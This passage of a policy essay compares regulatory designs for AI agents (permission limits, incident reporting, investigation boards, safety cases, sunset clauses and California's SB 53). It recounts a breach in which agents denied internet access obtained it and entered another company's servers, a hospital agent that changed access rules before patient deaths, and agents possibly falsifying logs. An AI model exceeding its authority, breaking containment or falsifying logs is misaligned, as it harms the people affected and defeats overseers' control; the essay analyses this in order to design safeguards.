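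A legislature that imposes duties of this kind has to decide how detailed to make them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a particular test protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. One of the paper's example rules would require developers to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A legislature that adopted it in 2024 would have written one training method into law without affecting the scores that developers later used for agents.

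Schuett and colleagues recommend beginning mostly with principles and making the requirements more specific as knowledge improves. They also recommend having regulators and outside experts watch closely how companies apply the principles, and urgently hiring people who can do this. Under a principle that agents must stay within their authority, the hospital developer could not defend itself merely by producing 200 easy tests. But it could argue for years about what the principle meant, and an inspectorate with three engineers would probably lose. This approach depends on regulators being able to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate even though they know too little to write detailed rules. That seems plausible if they can examine the company's evidence, but the record of New York City's hiring law is a reason for caution.

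### Limits on what an agent may do

Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organizations adopt AI, argues in Common Dreams that regulators should focus less on how intelligent a system is and more on what it is allowed to do. An agent that summarizes memos would face few requirements. One that can log in to important systems, run code or spend money would need limited credentials, strict logs, human approval for major actions and a reliable way to shut it down.

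These limits would be fairly easy to enforce. An inspector can check whether a hospital has given an agent the right to change access rules without settling what superintelligence means or understanding how the model works. The limits could apply in every industry and inside AI companies, so they would cover much more than the hospital ban. They could also have saved the four patients. If changes to access rules had needed a second person's approval on a separate system, the administrator's password alone would not have been enough to change them.

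Tsipursky says authority is easier to observe because a system either can or cannot reach a protected database. The breach suggests this is only partly true. OpenAI had not given its agents internet access, and an inspector who read the settings in June would have recorded that they had none, but the agents got access anyway. An inspector can see what the company has permitted, but may not be able to see the flaws that let an agent reach more until the agent uses them.

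Permission limits therefore treat a symptom, because they leave the agent's tendency to exceed its authority as strong as before. They can still save lives, but they would work less well as agents became better at finding flaws. Clear limits also help uncover the cause, because an agent that crosses one leaves evidence that something is wrong with its training. Tsipursky also wants mandatory reports and independent reviews, which would make use of that evidence.

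### The designs compared

The answers below again concern agents acting beyond their authorization, and assume that each design works about as well as its supporters hope.

| Design | Would it have prevented the breach? | Does it reach the same cause in other domains? | Does it apply to training and internal use? | Would it work on more capable systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of precursors | Perhaps, if OpenAI had reported the activity in May | Yes, if reports record causes | Yes, if tests count | Only while people can detect the incidents |
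| Independent investigation | No, though it might prevent the next one | Yes, when investigators find the cause | Yes, with access to training records | Less well if agents falsify their logs |
| Safety cases | Perhaps, if a reviewer had doubted the containment | Yes, if they must cover training | Yes, if the duty begins before release | In principle, but good evidence gets harder to produce |
| Risk-management duties | Perhaps, depending on the company's precautions | Yes, if the company looks for causes | Yes under SB 53, much less under Stoica's proposal | If the company keeps its precautions current |
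| Permission limits | Probably not, because the agents broke through the limit they had | They reduce the damage but leave the cause | Yes, if they cover the developer's own agents | Poorly, unless containment improves too |

The designs would work better together. A board would use the reports to choose which incidents to investigate, and reviewers could use its findings to decide which claims in a safety case to distrust.

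### Preparing before a disaster

A legislature has little time to design an investigation board in the nine weeks after a disaster. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, told Mission Local that in national security "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do". California had a stronger bill ready in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a shutdown mechanism. Its author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the breach. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill would at least have given outside auditors a legal right to examine OpenAI's safety practices.

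In October 2024, Anthropic warned of knee-jerk regulation and gave governments eighteen months to act. That period ended in April 2026, three months before the breach. California and New York had passed laws by then, but Congress had not. The warning has proved only partly right, since some of the main federal bills were not hasty reactions to the breach.

Legislators can also test a draft on imaginary incidents, much as Gomez and colleagues tested their own reporting criteria on ten cases. For each case, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered a response, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. The criteria flagged a state-sponsored cyberattack but excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even though they included a step for near misses. If California's drafters had imagined an agent that broke out of a test and into another company's servers, they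 would probably have found the gap in SB 53 without a real breach. They might have left the gap on purpose, since the Office of Emergency Services says the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

A law can also commit the government to a response in advance. For example, if an AI agent gets into another organization's systems without permission, the law could require its developer to preserve the records, admit investigators within 48 hours and keep similar agents away from passwords until the investigators report. Legislators would agree to this before they knew which company or industry would suffer, so they would have less reason to protect a favorite or punish an enemy. The trigger could still miss an unfamiliar kind of failure. Committing to an investigation is therefore safer than committing to a particular ban, because investigators can follow evidence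 that the drafters did not expect.

Scheduled reviews offer a second chance to correct a rule. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, which determine who has to comply. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If that definition excludes most incidents, the summary may be almost empty, and legislators could take that as good news. A better review would also cover serious incidents that companies did not have to report.

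An expiry date doesn't guarantee a serious review. Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and after short extensions Congress made fourteen of them permanent. An expiry date can also end a useful law by accident, as when American security rules for chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew them. It would be safer to keep an AI safety rule in force and require the legislature to vote by a fixed date on whether to change it. The legislature would also receive an independent report on incidents the rule had missed.

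### The case for a narrow rule

Rules that target the underlying cause may be too ambitious. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 for relying on disclosure and avoiding rigid technical requirements. Researchers have not agreed on standards for dangerous behavior, so a legislature that tried to regulate the cause might choose the wrong one, at great expense.

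In the earlier model, a flawed rule lowers catastrophic risk by $se$, where $s$ is the share of the risk it reaches and $e$ is the fraction of that share it removes. This objection succeeds when the narrow rule has the higher $se$. In an invented example, a narrow rule reaches 10 percent of the risk and removes 80 percent of that share, while an ambitious rule reaches 60 percent but is so vague that it removes only 5 percent of what it reaches. The narrow rule then removes 8 percent of the total risk and the ambitious one 3 percent. The ambitious rule would have to remove more than about 13 percent of the risk it reaches to do better. This argument does not support the hospital ban, because its $s$ is close to zero.

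The objection is strongest against Khanna's idea and against safety cases that require proof nobody can supply, and much weaker against reporting and investigation. An inspector can easily check whether a company filed a report within 72 hours or handed over its training records, and neither duty requires anyone to understand the cause beforehand. The duties can be narrow as long as a broad range of events triggers them. SB 53 has both narrow duties and narrow triggers, and by the state's own account it did not require a report of the year's best-known AI incident.

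A legislature can also pass a narrow rule and a deeper one together. In the ninth week after the hospital deaths, it could ban agents from hospitals and add a clause giving independent investigators the training records of the agent that caused the deaths, though the developer would probably fight the clause harder than the ban.
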